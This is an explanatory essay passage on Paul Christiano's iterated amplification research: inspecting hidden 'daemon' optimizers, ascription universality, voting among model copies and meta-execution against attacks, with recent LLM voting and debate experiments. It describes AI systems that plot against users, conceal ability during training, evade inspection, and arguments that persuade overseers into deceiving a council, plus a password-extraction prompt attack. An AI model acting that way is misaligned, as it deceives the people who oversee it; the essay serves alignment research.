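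The answer about formal steps is nearly a concession of Zhu's third step, because people who manipulate symbols by rule, without the intuition that gives the symbols meaning, are much like transistors. Christiano himself saw the difficulty, which is that Hughs who handle a theory only formally need some way to tell whether it just makes predictions or is itself an optimizer with its own aims.

### Inspecting what nobody understands

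Christiano's answer was the inspection he had proposed for daemons, with the Hughs dividing the work. Their good intentions can then affect the whole even if no Hugh steers the calculation, because they examine it and refuse to use it if they find a plot.

His argument that the chain of inspections ends is an induction on the difficulty of searches. Suppose the tree can safely carry out every search easier than, say, a search through ten million ridership formulas. It runs that search, gets a formula and inspects it. If the searches needed for the inspection are easier than the original one, they are safe by assumption, so the inspection is safe and the formula is safe to use. The induction starts from the easiest searches, which Hugh can do in his head.

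Christiano had some reason to think the searches inside the formula would be easier. The Hughs chose the formula by running it and ten million other formulas on their old records, so running it once on those records takes less computation than the whole search. But a calculation can be much harder to understand than to run. A chess program may choose a move by comparing millions of positions, and working out why it chose that move may take a person more work than the program did. If understanding a daemon takes a harder search than finding it did, the induction fails, because the inspection depends on a search that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

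The Hughs who look for a daemon's plan to persuade Hugh are also at risk, because they will read the plan and it may persuade them. Security amplification would have to protect them.

The model from one round of training helps to inspect the calculations and models of the next, so a daemon that gets into one model can approve daemons in later ones. The safety argument for the whole method therefore fails if any one round adds a harmful optimization, in either amplification or distillation.

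The commenter who doubted that a week is long enough thought the proposal only moved the burden to designing a method that combines many small pieces of thinking into a large one. That seemed to him about as hard as the original alignment problem. He gave the example of people who search a game tree by hand, each looking at one position and reporting a score. As long as they do their jobs faithfully, the result depends on whether tree search was the right method and whether the scores at the end are any good, not on whether the people are kind.

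Christiano's reply dealt mostly with speed and memory. The commenter had argued that branches of a search often need to learn from one another, which is impossible when people can only report upwards. Christiano answered that a branch can run the other branch again as part of its own work, and that the waste would not matter because nobody ever runs the full tree.

The objection about the method is right. Under Christiano's own assumption, the safety of the tree comes from how the Hughs divide and recombine questions, not from their character. But the problem is still easier than before, because people can write a method down, study it and try it out on small trees, all of which are harder to do with the aims of a powerful model. However, tests on small trees may not reveal the searches that appear in larger ones.

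### Ascription universality

Christiano needed to state more clearly what it would mean for the tree to understand a calculation well enough to inspect it. By January 2019 he had proposed a definition, ascription universality, in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system such as HCH is universal if it is better informed than any simpler calculation. He chose the awkward name partly to signal that he expected a better definition to replace it.

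The first difficulty is saying what a calculation believes. People can find out what the tree believes by asking it questions, but a ridership formula cannot answer questions in English, and a daemon would not answer them honestly. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. For example, if a chess program's moves make sense only on the assumption that a certain line wins for Black, an observer may say that the program believes this. A method of ascription is reasonable if it does not itself do the difficult computation. Christiano could not make this condition precise, and he called it the biggest source of informality in the definition.

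He then had to say what makes one set of beliefs better informed than another. He could not require the better-informed side to be more accurate about everything, because even someone who learns a true fact will change his mind in the wrong direction on some questions. Instead he defined the comparison from the point of view of an observer. Write 𝔼[X] for the observer's estimate of some quantity X, 𝔼¹[X] for the tree's estimate and 𝔼²[X] for the estimate ascribed to the calculation. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

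𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The vertical bar means "given", and Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is any suitably simple fact about what the two sides believe. In words, if the observer learns any such fact, his best estimate of X is the same as his best estimate of the answer the tree would give for X.

Suppose the observer is a city councillor, and X is the number of people who will ride the second line each day. The tree's estimate is 40,000 and the formula's is 55,000. If the tree dominates the formula, a councillor who hears both figures should expect about 40,000 riders. If the formula's figure would raise his expectation to 45,000, then he thinks it reflects information that the tree's does not, and the tree does not dominate the formula.

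No single system can dominate every calculation, because there is always a calculation more complex than the system. Christiano therefore defines a family of systems, A[·], and matches each calculation C with a member A[C] that has somewhat more resources. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs of A[C] dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable method ascribes to C. He hoped, for example, that for some constant *k*, HCH with a budget of *kn* could dominate HCH with a budget of *n*. In a practical version, A[C] could also study C directly, including its training data.

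The obvious use for the definition was on programs that a search finds because they work well on old data, and that people then apply to new cases, as the Hughs do with their ridership formula. Christiano considered limiting the definition to these programs, but it would then miss the selection among ideas in a large group of humans. Nobody sets up that selection as a search, but he thought it might produce systems that could be said to have beliefs. For example, a warning that has evolved to make Hughs pass it on would, in effect, contain knowledge about how to influence Hughs, and a universal tree would need that knowledge too. His other, less interesting reason for the broad definition was that he saw no easy way to simplify it.

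If the tree satisfied the definition, it would be hard to trick. Christiano's example is a calculation that designs a computer with a hidden back door for an attacker. If the back door will work, A[C] includes knowledge of it. The same holds for a calculation that exploits a predictable flaw in the tree's reasoning, such as a habit of being too optimistic about certain plans.

The guarantee covers only what the observer has reason to expect. A calculation may still beat the tree by luck if it acts on an assumption that the tree considers silly but that happens to be true. A search through enough candidates will find lucky ones, so Christiano proposes treating the whole search as the calculation C. The tree then has to be better informed than the selection process too.

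Evan Hubinger argues in *Nuances with ascription universality* that making all the internals of a finished AI system transparent might not be enough unless researchers could do the same for the training process that produced it. The inspection argument depends on a daemon working out its plot while it runs. Training may instead have turned the plot into fixed responses, such as a rule that lowers the forecast whenever the records mention a council vote. An inspector would find the rule but no reasoning about deceiving anybody, because the reason for the rule would lie in the training process that selected it.

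Christiano also worked through some calculations that might be hard for a tree to dominate. The easiest is a program that makes predictions by logical deduction from a few assumptions. The Hughs can follow its steps, see that the assumptions would explain the old data well, conclude that they are probably true, and then deduce the same predictions. An atom-by-atom simulation of a room is harder. It may imply a lot about what the people in the room are doing, but the Hughs must first work out which groups of atoms are the people.

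Christiano's strangest example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. It chooses the table that maximizes a certain mathematical quantity, subject to constraints, and reads its prediction from one corner. Each row stands for some fact about the world, but the program doesn't label them. The Hughs can easily learn that the predictions are good. To learn what else the table represents, they have to guess what the rows mean, and they can test a guess by checking whether it explains the constraints in terms of facts they already know. Christiano hoped that finding the meanings would not be much harder than finding the program, and called the discussion "pretty speculative". He was much more worried about opaque programs like this, which simply work, than about agents that reason their way to designing new agents.

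If the program contained a daemon, its plot might be in one of the unlabelled rows. The definition identifies the right difficulty but does not remove it. The tree must be able to interpret kinds of reasoning that people did not invent. Christiano offered reasons to hope that it can, but no proof.

One commenter argued that behaviour alone does not determine what an imperfect reasoner believes, so people who ascribe beliefs to a calculation are choosing those beliefs themselves. Christiano had tried to avoid this problem by requiring the tree to dominate every reasonable ascription, so that nobody had to decide which was correct. Another commenter asked what happens if the observer knows something that the tree does not, such as a random number he has just thought of. The equation then fails, because the tree's estimate of the number is not the observer's best estimate. Christiano accepted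 that the system has to know every particular fact the observer knows, and hoped that a better definition would remove the dependence on an observer.

Christiano did not expect HCH to be universal if its people could receive any input, because complicated inputs are likely to make a person behave badly. He therefore wanted to restrict what each person sees. But restricted people lose some of the knowledge that only a larger input brings out, so a tree of them cannot dominate an observer who still has it. Christiano suggested judging the tree from the point of view of an equally restricted observer, which left the question of why that observer's judgment should make anyone feel safe. He thought this was probably all right but "definitely subtle".

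He then applied universality to malign processes within the tree. He proposed a filter, a second tree of the same people that receives a complete record of the questions and answers in the first. The filter looks for the best argument that something in the record is wrong, then decides whether that argument justifies rejecting the record. If it rejects the record, the person who asked never sees the first tree's answer. If a malign process knows why its attack will work, it cannot hide this from a filter that is universal for it.

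The filter needs a larger budget than the tree it checks. Hughs do all its work, so it can fail in the same ways they can. Christiano had it repeat each check three times and take the majority verdict, which guards against random failures but not against an argument in the record that converts any Hugh who reads it.

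## Can voting among copies remove rare failures?

Even if each Hugh rarely fails, a large group of them fails often. Christiano illustrated this with arithmetic in a post of 20 October 2016 and proposed reliability amplification as a remedy. Suppose the Hugh at the top splits a question among ten copies, each with a 1% chance of failing, and a single failure spoils the answer. All ten behave well with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the combined answer is bad 9.6% of the time. A model that imitates the group fails at the same rate, and an answer that combines ten calls to that model is bad 63% of the time. After one more round, almost every answer is bad.

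The assumption that one failure spoils everything is too pessimistic for honest mistakes. For example, a wrong price for steel rail seldom changes which transit design is chosen. The assumption is more reasonable for malign failures, because a hostile copy will choose the false report that does the most damage.

### Three agents and a vote

Christiano treats an agent as a random draw from a distribution A over policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A benign policy never works against its users on any input. A is ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some benign distribution is at most ε, meaning that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most ε. Roughly, the draw produces a benign agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. Reliability amplification has to turn A into a new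 distribution that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε, without losing much ability.

For a single decision, his scheme has four steps:

1. Draw three agents from A.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Carry out the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

If all three agents are benign, so is the result. If two or three are hostile, the group fails. This has probability 3ε² − 2ε³, where ε is the chance that any one agent is hostile, or about 0.03% when ε is 1%. Exactly one agent is hostile about 3% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random would then pick the hostile one a third of the time, which brings the total failure rate back to about 1%. So the scheme helps only if two benign agents can recognise each other, or each other's good proposals, better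 than chance.

In the ideal case, voting cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.03%. A combination of ten such groups, each working on part of a question, then fails about 0.3% of the time, less often than the single agent. If voting only halves the failure rate, to 0.5%, the combination fails about 5% of the time, more often than the single agent. The table repeats this cycle, with each new model starting at the failure rate of the previous combination.

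| Rounds | No vote | Vote halves the failure rate | Ideal vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 63% | 22% | 0.03% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 69% | 0.0002% |

Even with an ideal vote, the ten-part combination adds more failures than the vote removes if the starting failure rate is above about 3.5%. At 1%, the vote reduces failures overall only if a lone hostile agent wins no more than about one vote in 40.

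### The price of a vote

A weaker vote can still work if the group repeats it. If each vote halves the failure rate, four layers of voting reduce a 1% rate to about 0.06%, and the chance that at least one of ten parts fails is then about 0.6%. But four layers need 81 agents, and each layer makes the agents less capable, because they spend part of their limited time arguing and criticising proposals instead of thinking about the question.

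Christiano therefore asked when the two kinds of amplification together make a system both more capable and more reliable. Suppose a vote divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while a combination multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. After *a* votes and *b* combinations, the failure rate has changed by a factor of R′ᵇ/Rᵃ and capability by *b*Δ′ − *a*Δ. The failure rate falls if *a/b* is greater than log R′/log R. Capability rises if *a/b* is less than Δ′/Δ. Some mixture of votes and combinations achieves both only if the first of these limits is below the second, which rearranges to

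Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

If a vote halves the failure rate and a combination raises it tenfold, it takes 3.3 votes to offset each combination, so a combination has to add more than 3.3 times the capability that one vote removes. An ideal vote at ε = 1% divides the failure rate by about 33, so a combination has to add only about two-thirds of the capability that a vote removes. As ε shrinks, an ideal vote becomes more effective, and some number of combinations will always make up for the capability it removes. Christiano thought the general condition was quite plausible but not certain. He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the training process limits how far the failure rate can fall.

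Two years later Christiano and colleagues said that collaboration only has to help at all. If ten agents together do 10% better than one, their output is still a useful training signal. But on the same scale, a 10% gain outweighs the overhead of 3.3 votes only if each vote adds less than about 3%. Discussion can easily add more than that. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports experiments in which a system with 515% coordination overhead did no better than one with 285%.

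### Agreeing on an answer

A computer can guard against faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because there is one right result, and every fault-free run produces it. Christiano pointed out that agents may have many good answers to choose from. Suppose each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers cannot agree with one another, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no scheme can push the failure rate below 1%. Approval voting reduces the problem, because a Hugh who proposed a tunnel can also approve a sensible bridge. But the Hughs must still be able to recognise good proposals that they would not have made themselves.

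Voting is harder to apply to a sequence of decisions. Suppose three Hughs advise the council for a month, and one proposes a tunnel because he privately plans a later line that could share it. The other two have different plans. If the tunnel wins the first vote and its proposer then turns hostile, the others cannot continue his plan because they do not know what the tunnel was for. Christiano answered that the agents must turn any private plan into a shared one that serves the same purpose. It would also be enough for any two agents to share a plan if the third could settle later disputes between them.

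Language models are not yet good at a much simpler version of this. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of model-based agents exchange messages and try to settle on a number, although no agent had a stake in which one. They could not agree reliably even when all of them were honest. Larger groups and groups with a few malicious members did worse.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) cites a classical theorem that agents following fixed rules can guarantee agreement despite B misbehaving members only if there are at least 3B + 1 agents in all, so three agents are too few if one misbehaves. The theorem applies to agents that must agree by messaging one another, so it does not rule out a vote counted by a simple program. It is more worrying for the shared plan, which the agents have to work out in conversation. The paper also finds that language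 models can fail to agree even in groups well above the required size.

### One clever adversary

The scheme also assumes that the three agents are about equally capable. If one is hostile and the other two block its proposal, it can still argue and vote, so it can tip the choice between their two proposals towards the one with a flaw they have not noticed. Honest agents of equal ability can offset this by favouring the better proposal, but a much cleverer hostile agent will find flaws they cannot see. Christiano thought that probably no scheme could work if each agent had a large chance of being a friendly human and a small chance of being a malicious superintelligence.

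In iterated amplification, the three agents would normally come from the same round of training, so a large gap in ability is unlikely. An agent that had concealed some of its ability during training would be an exception.

### Failures that depend on the question

A commenter on the post pointed out that the scheme assumes agents have only a small chance of failure on every input, because voting makes failure more likely on any question where most agents fail. Christiano agreed. His definition requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs, and he left security amplification to handle failures triggered by particular inputs.

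The commenter then asked why there would be any failures left to remove, since an agent that is benign on every input never fails. Christiano's definition suggests that the chance lies in which agent is drawn. Training might produce a benign model 99 times out of 100 and a hostile one otherwise. In that case, three copies of one trained model are a single draw, so they are either all benign or all hostile. Another commenter similarly said that combining three identical agents is useless. Voting can protect against a bad training run only if the developers train several models separately. Voting among copies of one model can remove only the failures that vary from one call to the next.

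Christiano thought that training by imitation, with or without reinforcement learning, needed explicit reliability amplification. Pure reinforcement learning already provides some of that protection. An imitator copies the overseer's occasional bad actions, but a reinforcement learner looks for the action with the highest average rating. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, those failures change an action's average rating by at most 0.01. A terrible action still scores far below a good one, so the agent avoids it. The protection is incomplete because no real training process finds the best action every time, and the next round of amplification will multiply any remaining chance of a bad decision.

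Richard Möhn wanted to measure how far such protection goes. In *Announcing the Farlamp project* he planned to take the question-answering system that Christiano and colleagues had built in 2018, convert it from supervised to reinforcement learning, deliberately make its overseer fail, and see whether the failure rate rose or fell. Christiano funded the work. Möhn's first experiments used a tiny version of the original supervised system on easy tasks, and the trained model became more reliable than the overseer that trained it. This is probably because random errors in the training answers do not form a pattern, so the model mostly learns from the correct ones.

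The result is encouraging but narrow. The tasks had exact answers, and if the overseer had consistently made the same error on a certain kind of question, the model would probably have learned it. Möhn said that the small scale limited what he could learn and that his own mistakes had made some of the other results useless. He left alignment research in 2020, before he had finished the comparison with reinforcement learning.

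### A million steps, and a puzzle that voting could not solve

Voting among language models can work extremely well when each question has one right answer and the answers are easy to compare. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). The player moves a stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and every one had to be right.

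Each call to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, made a single move. The prompt gave the positions of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The system, called MAKER, sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

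If one answer is right with probability *p* and competes with a single wrong answer, the chance that the right one first gets *k* votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With a single call per step, the run would almost certainly fail. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

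These figures depend on errors being independent, which Meyerson and colleagues checked by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps. No step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, one step took 18 rounds of voting. In both wrong answers they print for that step, the model misread the same peg, taking its top disk to be 14 instead of 2. The two answers put the moved disk at opposite ends of a list, so the system counted them as different and the wrong vote was split.

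The task was also easier than a tree's work because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, the ability to come up with a plan. In a smaller trial closer to HCH, some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, this system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, though anyone can check those answers with a calculator.

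*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. It too gave the models the strategy and had each call make one move. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but once *n* reached 12, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time. Adding votes did not help, because the model kept voting for the same wrong answer. If the right answer has a 40% chance against one wrong rival, the formula above gives it a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes and less than 2% when it is ten.

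The commenter had described this failure in reply to Christiano. Splitting the work into single moves failed with o4-mini beyond *n* = 11, although the puzzle takes only 168 moves when *n* is 12. Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini to solve it up to *n* = 13 by having the model predict eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed, so that it might notice a contradiction caused by a wrong move. This gives each call a longer stretch of the problem to work on, whereas security amplification tries to show each copy as little as possible. Different models also tended to fail on different moves, which suggests that a vote among several models might avoid some shared errors.

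### How different are the voters?

Correlated errors reduce the effective number of voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which N voters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. If ρ is 0.5, three voters are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. When all the votes come from one model, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right as more votes are added.

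Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

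Distillation makes the problem worse. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system that uses panels of model judges, includes a proposition that judges distilled from the same teacher lose their independence. When the teacher is wrong, students that copy it faithfully make the same mistakes. In iterated amplification, every copy of a model has the same teacher, the amplified system from the previous round. Christiano's early code placed the vote directly before the amplification step, where it can catch failures that arise by chance in a particular call but cannot remove errors that the previous round of training put into every copy.

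Talking before the vote makes the voters even less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected for the same number of rounds. Debate improved only slightly on the first vote and made the groups more likely to be unanimously wrong.

Other experiments suggest how this happens. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models often gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that debate could lower accuracy even when the stronger models were in the majority. According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), majority pressure makes agents less likely to correct a mistake. In a manual review of 100 failed debates, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistakes.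 In another 17, an agent gave the right answer but it was not selected as the final answer.

These agents made honest mistakes, and a hostile agent would probably argue more skilfully. But Christiano's agents cannot skip the conversation, because they need it to agree on one good answer among many and to share a plan.

### Checking instead of matching

Watts and Sokol (2026) tested a kind of approval vote for single decisions, without any conversation, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model writes an answer, and several independent checkers each accept or reject it. If too few accept, the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again. The answers don't have to match, so the method can work even when there are thousands of good answers.

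They deliberately chose inputs that often made the model fail. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave in or made another error 62 times out of 100. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's insistence. When the system required four of six checkers to accept an answer, 15.6% of the answers it released were wrong, at about 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the other test, a prompt tricked a customer-service chatbot into revealing a password 22% of the time, and the same rule cut this to 3.2%.

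Voting helped even on an input that made the model fail more than half the time, because checking an answer was easier than producing one. The checkers accepted about 73% of correct maths answers and 21% of wrong ones. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with computation as long as checkers accept some safe answer more often than any unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible answers is huge, as in the brute-force searches that worried Christiano.

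## Can dividing a question into small pieces block an attack?

Voting cannot stop an attack, because an argument that converts one Hugh will also convert the other copies who read it. On 26 October 2016, six days after his post on voting, Christiano proposed a separate remedy called security amplification, which combines agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. His method was to divide every question into pieces so small that nobody in the group reads the attack.

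### How hard is the attack to find?

Christiano measures a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, which means something like "fails to do even roughly what we want". The task is to use a policy A that answers in a second to build a policy A⁺ that may take a day to answer but is significantly more secure.

He preferred this measure to the share of possible inputs that are bad. An attacker does not pick inputs at random, and one who knows what to aim for can easily write a bad input even if such inputs are extremely rare. If finding one is exponentially hard, nobody will encounter one in practice.

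Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. For illustration, suppose an attacker needs one day to find an argument that converts Hugh. After 30 rounds, the attacker would need about a month if each round added a day, but about three million years if each round doubled the time. Christiano acknowledged that difficulty is not a single number, and asked only that some reasonable measure of it rise this way. The starting agent must also be fairly secure. He thought people were secure enough, because other people cannot reliably exploit them.

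Shortly before the post appeared, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, told Christiano he hoped that controlling AI would not require this kind of security. He knew two ways to secure a computer system, proving that it is secure and finding its weaknesses before an attacker does. He thought that it was very hard to define an attacker of limited intelligence precisely enough for a proof, and that searching for weaknesses fails if the attacker is even slightly smarter than the defenders. Christiano said he had nothing close to a solution, but his proposal tries to avoid both methods. It is supposed to block weaknesses that nobody has identified, because Hugh cannot see all his own blind spots and the attacker may be cleverer than he is.

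People have many such weaknesses. Christiano mentions trickery, threats, bugs in the software through which people give their judgments, and "snow-crash-style weirdness", a reference to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which an image damages the minds of programmers who look at it. Training passes these weaknesses on to models. A model that imitates Hugh well will also imitate how he behaves after reading the argument for deceiving the council. A model that learns to win his approval may do worse, because searching hard for high approval tends to find cases where his approval is unreasonable.

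Security amplification is therefore applied between rounds of training. A model learns from Hugh and inherits his weaknesses, but a group of copies of the model is harder to attack. The next model learns from the group, and the cycle repeats. The models need not become more capable. If the process worked, people could use a weak but trustworthy agent to score the results of a very large search, such as the search for river crossings that ended with a proposal no Hugh could resist.

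### Meta-execution

Christiano proposed to divide the questions by meta-execution, which he summed up as strong HCH plus annotated functional programming plus "a level of indirection". In strong HCH, a Hugh can already use a pointer to refer to data he has not read. In meta-execution, everything the Hughs handle is a message, which is a piece of text that may include pointers to other messages or to copies. Each Hugh sees the text of only a few messages. He can open a pointer, create a new copy, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by writing his own reply.

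The first Hugh reads the question "What should an agent in state [a] do after receiving input [b]?", where [a] and [b] are pointers, instead of the user's request. Donovan suggested in *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?* that this indirection mainly provides security and the rest of the scheme mainly provides capability. That seems right, because without the indirection the first Hugh would read the whole input, including any attack in it.

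Suppose a councillor types "The tunnel is not safe" into a system that advises on the transit plan. The table shows one way for the Hughs to work out what this means, following a procedure that Christiano sketched for translating sentences. Each row belongs to a different Hugh, and the pointers [e] and [f] lead to the words "The tunnel" and "is not safe".

| What the copy reads | What he answers after asking others |
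|---|---|
| What are the words in the string with characters [c]? | The list of words [d] |
| What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words [d]? | The assertion that [h] satisfies [i] |
| What are the likely meanings of the phrase with list of words [e]? | A noun phrase that refers to [h] |
| What are the likely meanings of the phrase with list of words [f]? | A verb phrase that ascribes [i], which is the lack of property [j] |
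| What property does the word "safe" describe? | [j], being unlikely to injure the people who use it |

The copy in the second row tries all four ways of dividing the list in two. For each division, he asks for the likely meanings of both parts, then asks how plausible each combination is. He reads descriptions such as "a noun phrase that refers to [h]" and never sees the words themselves. Only the copies at the bottom read words from the sentence, and each reads one.

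The first Hugh learns that the user claims [h] satisfies [i]. He can ask whether [h] belongs to the plan described in [a], ask how to handle this kind of objection, and compose a reply. The system then turns his reply into text through smaller questions about what string the agent should output, what the string's first character is, and what number stands for that character, until only yes-or-no questions remain. If a copy answers one of those with anything but yes or no, the system repeats the question.

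Nobody can change a message once it exists, so a copy of Hugh who sorts a list has to make a new one. Christiano's reason for this rule was safety. If the Hughs could overwrite shared memory, each would have to know what the others expected to find there. Under the rule, each only has to answer his own question accurately and helpfully. A budget keeps the tree finite. The first Hugh might have a billion operations, and he uses one each time he looks at a message or sends one. When he asks a question, he hands over part of what remains. A Hugh who runs out must reply at once, even if only to say that he needs more.

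Reading a message this carefully takes many questions. If the copies divide phrases in every possible way and never reuse an answer, they need 81 questions about phrases for a five-word sentence and more than a billion for a 20-word one. Training between rounds is meant to avoid most of these questions. A group that receives a thousand-word message only has to divide it into sentences, because the model it consults has already learned from a group that divided sentences into words.

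Some copies of Hugh read tiny fragments of the input. The rest are protected because they read messages from other Hughs, who try to avoid writing anything the reader could not handle. Christiano hoped that an attacker, who controls only the original input, would have to do extra work to overcome this. He describes the same kind of reader in *Universality and security amplification*. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls him a "low bandwidth overseer", who can pass information to other copies without looking at it.

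### A magic phrase

Christiano considered how meta-execution would handle several kinds of weakness. In his simplest example, an agent fails badly whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. To make the problem harder, he supposed that just thinking of the phrase triggers the failure. A Hugh who receives the text one letter at a time might reach "not playing so", wonder how it ends, think of solitaire and fail.

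If a councillor's message includes the phrase, the Hughs handle it as they did the sentence about the tunnel. Different copies read "not", "playing" and "solitaire", and the copies above them read only that [x] satisfies [y]. But the Hughs then write many messages about what the sentence means, and an attacker could try to get one of them to write the phrase himself. Christiano proposes that the Hughs vary their wording at random. They do not know which phrase to avoid, but if there are a thousand equally good ways to express something, an attacker will get the one he wants about once in a thousand attempts.

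This would not help if the phrase were a common one, such as "one more". Christiano accepted that an agent with such a weakness is not secure enough to begin with. A rare phrase may also appear by accident during a long calculation, and he left such accidents to reliability amplification. But the agents in his voting scheme read one another's proposals, so if one Hugh writes the magic phrase in his proposal, the other two will fail as well. To prevent this, they would have to compare proposals through pointers too.

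With that change, the defence is fairly convincing if particular words make Hugh fail, because the Hughs can say the same thing without using them. It is less convincing if the idea itself makes Hugh fail, since some copy may have to understand the whole idea to decide what to do about it. Christiano suggested testing this by choosing a simple idea and seeing whether a person can make decisions by meta-execution without ever encountering it, even when the inputs are adversarial.

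### Arguments that persuade too well

An unreasonably compelling argument persuades people without being good evidence for its conclusion. Christiano expected a good starting agent's beliefs to become more accurate when it heard arguments from humans. But he worried that some arguments from much more powerful minds might persuade people of almost anything.

Even if the Hughs divide such an argument into words, somebody eventually has to judge it, so they have to divide the judging too. A Hugh reads "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and decides how to find out without opening everything. Christiano believed that people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than reading the whole argument, and that these would be more accurate than relying directly on intuition. He had no convincing theory of this and called it a largely empirical question, which people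 could test without waiting for powerful AI.

Dividing a question can make the group more or less reliable than a single reader, depending on how careful the procedure is. Suppose someone argues that the city should fund any line that pays its way, that the second line pays its way, and that the city should therefore fund it. In the first premise, "pays its way" means that fares cover everything, including construction, but in the second it means only that they cover drivers and electricity. A Hugh who reads the whole argument quickly may miss the change. A copy who sees only a familiar pattern of pointers will always miss it, unless the procedure tells him to ask whether the phrase means the same thing both times.

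Christiano also needed a way to say when persuasion is unreasonable. If someone credibly tells Hugh that he will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, Hugh can accept X without hearing it. So an evaluation seems wrong if Hugh, after seeing exactly how it worked, thinks it should not have persuaded him.

Suppose an argument persuades Hugh, and after reading a summary of the steps that led to his conclusion, he still thinks he was right to be persuaded. He may be wrong because a single step concealed a trick, in which case another round of security amplification can divide that step further. But the summary may also have misled him by making a bad sequence of steps look good. He would then have to examine how he judged the summary, and the argument might persuade him there too, and at every level after that, a situation Christiano called a kind of fixed point.

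A fixed point would limit how secure the method could make the group. In the earlier example, the attacker needs one day at first, and every round doubles the time. If an argument that survives every level of scrutiny takes a thousand days to find, the difficulty rises for about ten rounds and then stops, because the attacker can use that argument against every later round.

Christiano was unsure how much this mattered. He found it very hard to construct a plausible example. He also thought that an argument that passed every level would probably be convincing for reasons the listener endorsed, in which case it might not be unreasonable.

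However, Hugh may endorse a bad reason. The consultant's report about the transit plan argued that the council was corrupt and that an honest adviser would deceive it. Suppose the facts in the report are true, and Hugh happens to believe that nobody owes honesty to corrupt officials. Every copy who checks the step from corruption to deception will approve it, and so will every copy who checks the checkers, because they are all Hugh. The report is then a fixed point, and writing it took no superhuman skill. Nothing has gone wrong by Hugh's standards, but the adviser's behaviour is bad by Christiano's test, because the adviser is no longer doing even roughly what the council wants.

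### Intuitions with no parts

Some judgments have no visible steps. A person may answer a question within twenty seconds and be unable to say where the answer came from. Christiano thought most of these intuitions might be right, but a few might be extremely unreliable. His example was a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person "freak out" and answer irrationally. An attacker could construct an argument whose most important step depends on such a question.

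The Hughs cannot inspect how an intuition works, but they can control how they use it. They can put the question to many copies with randomly varied details, to protect against weaknesses that depend on the exact wording. They can look at the question abstractly for reasons to distrust the answer, and compare the answer with reactions to similar questions. They can also treat the reaction as evidence rather than as the final answer. If a thought experiment convinces a copy that some action is extraordinarily important, Christiano would count that as "compelling but not overwhelming evidence" for the action.

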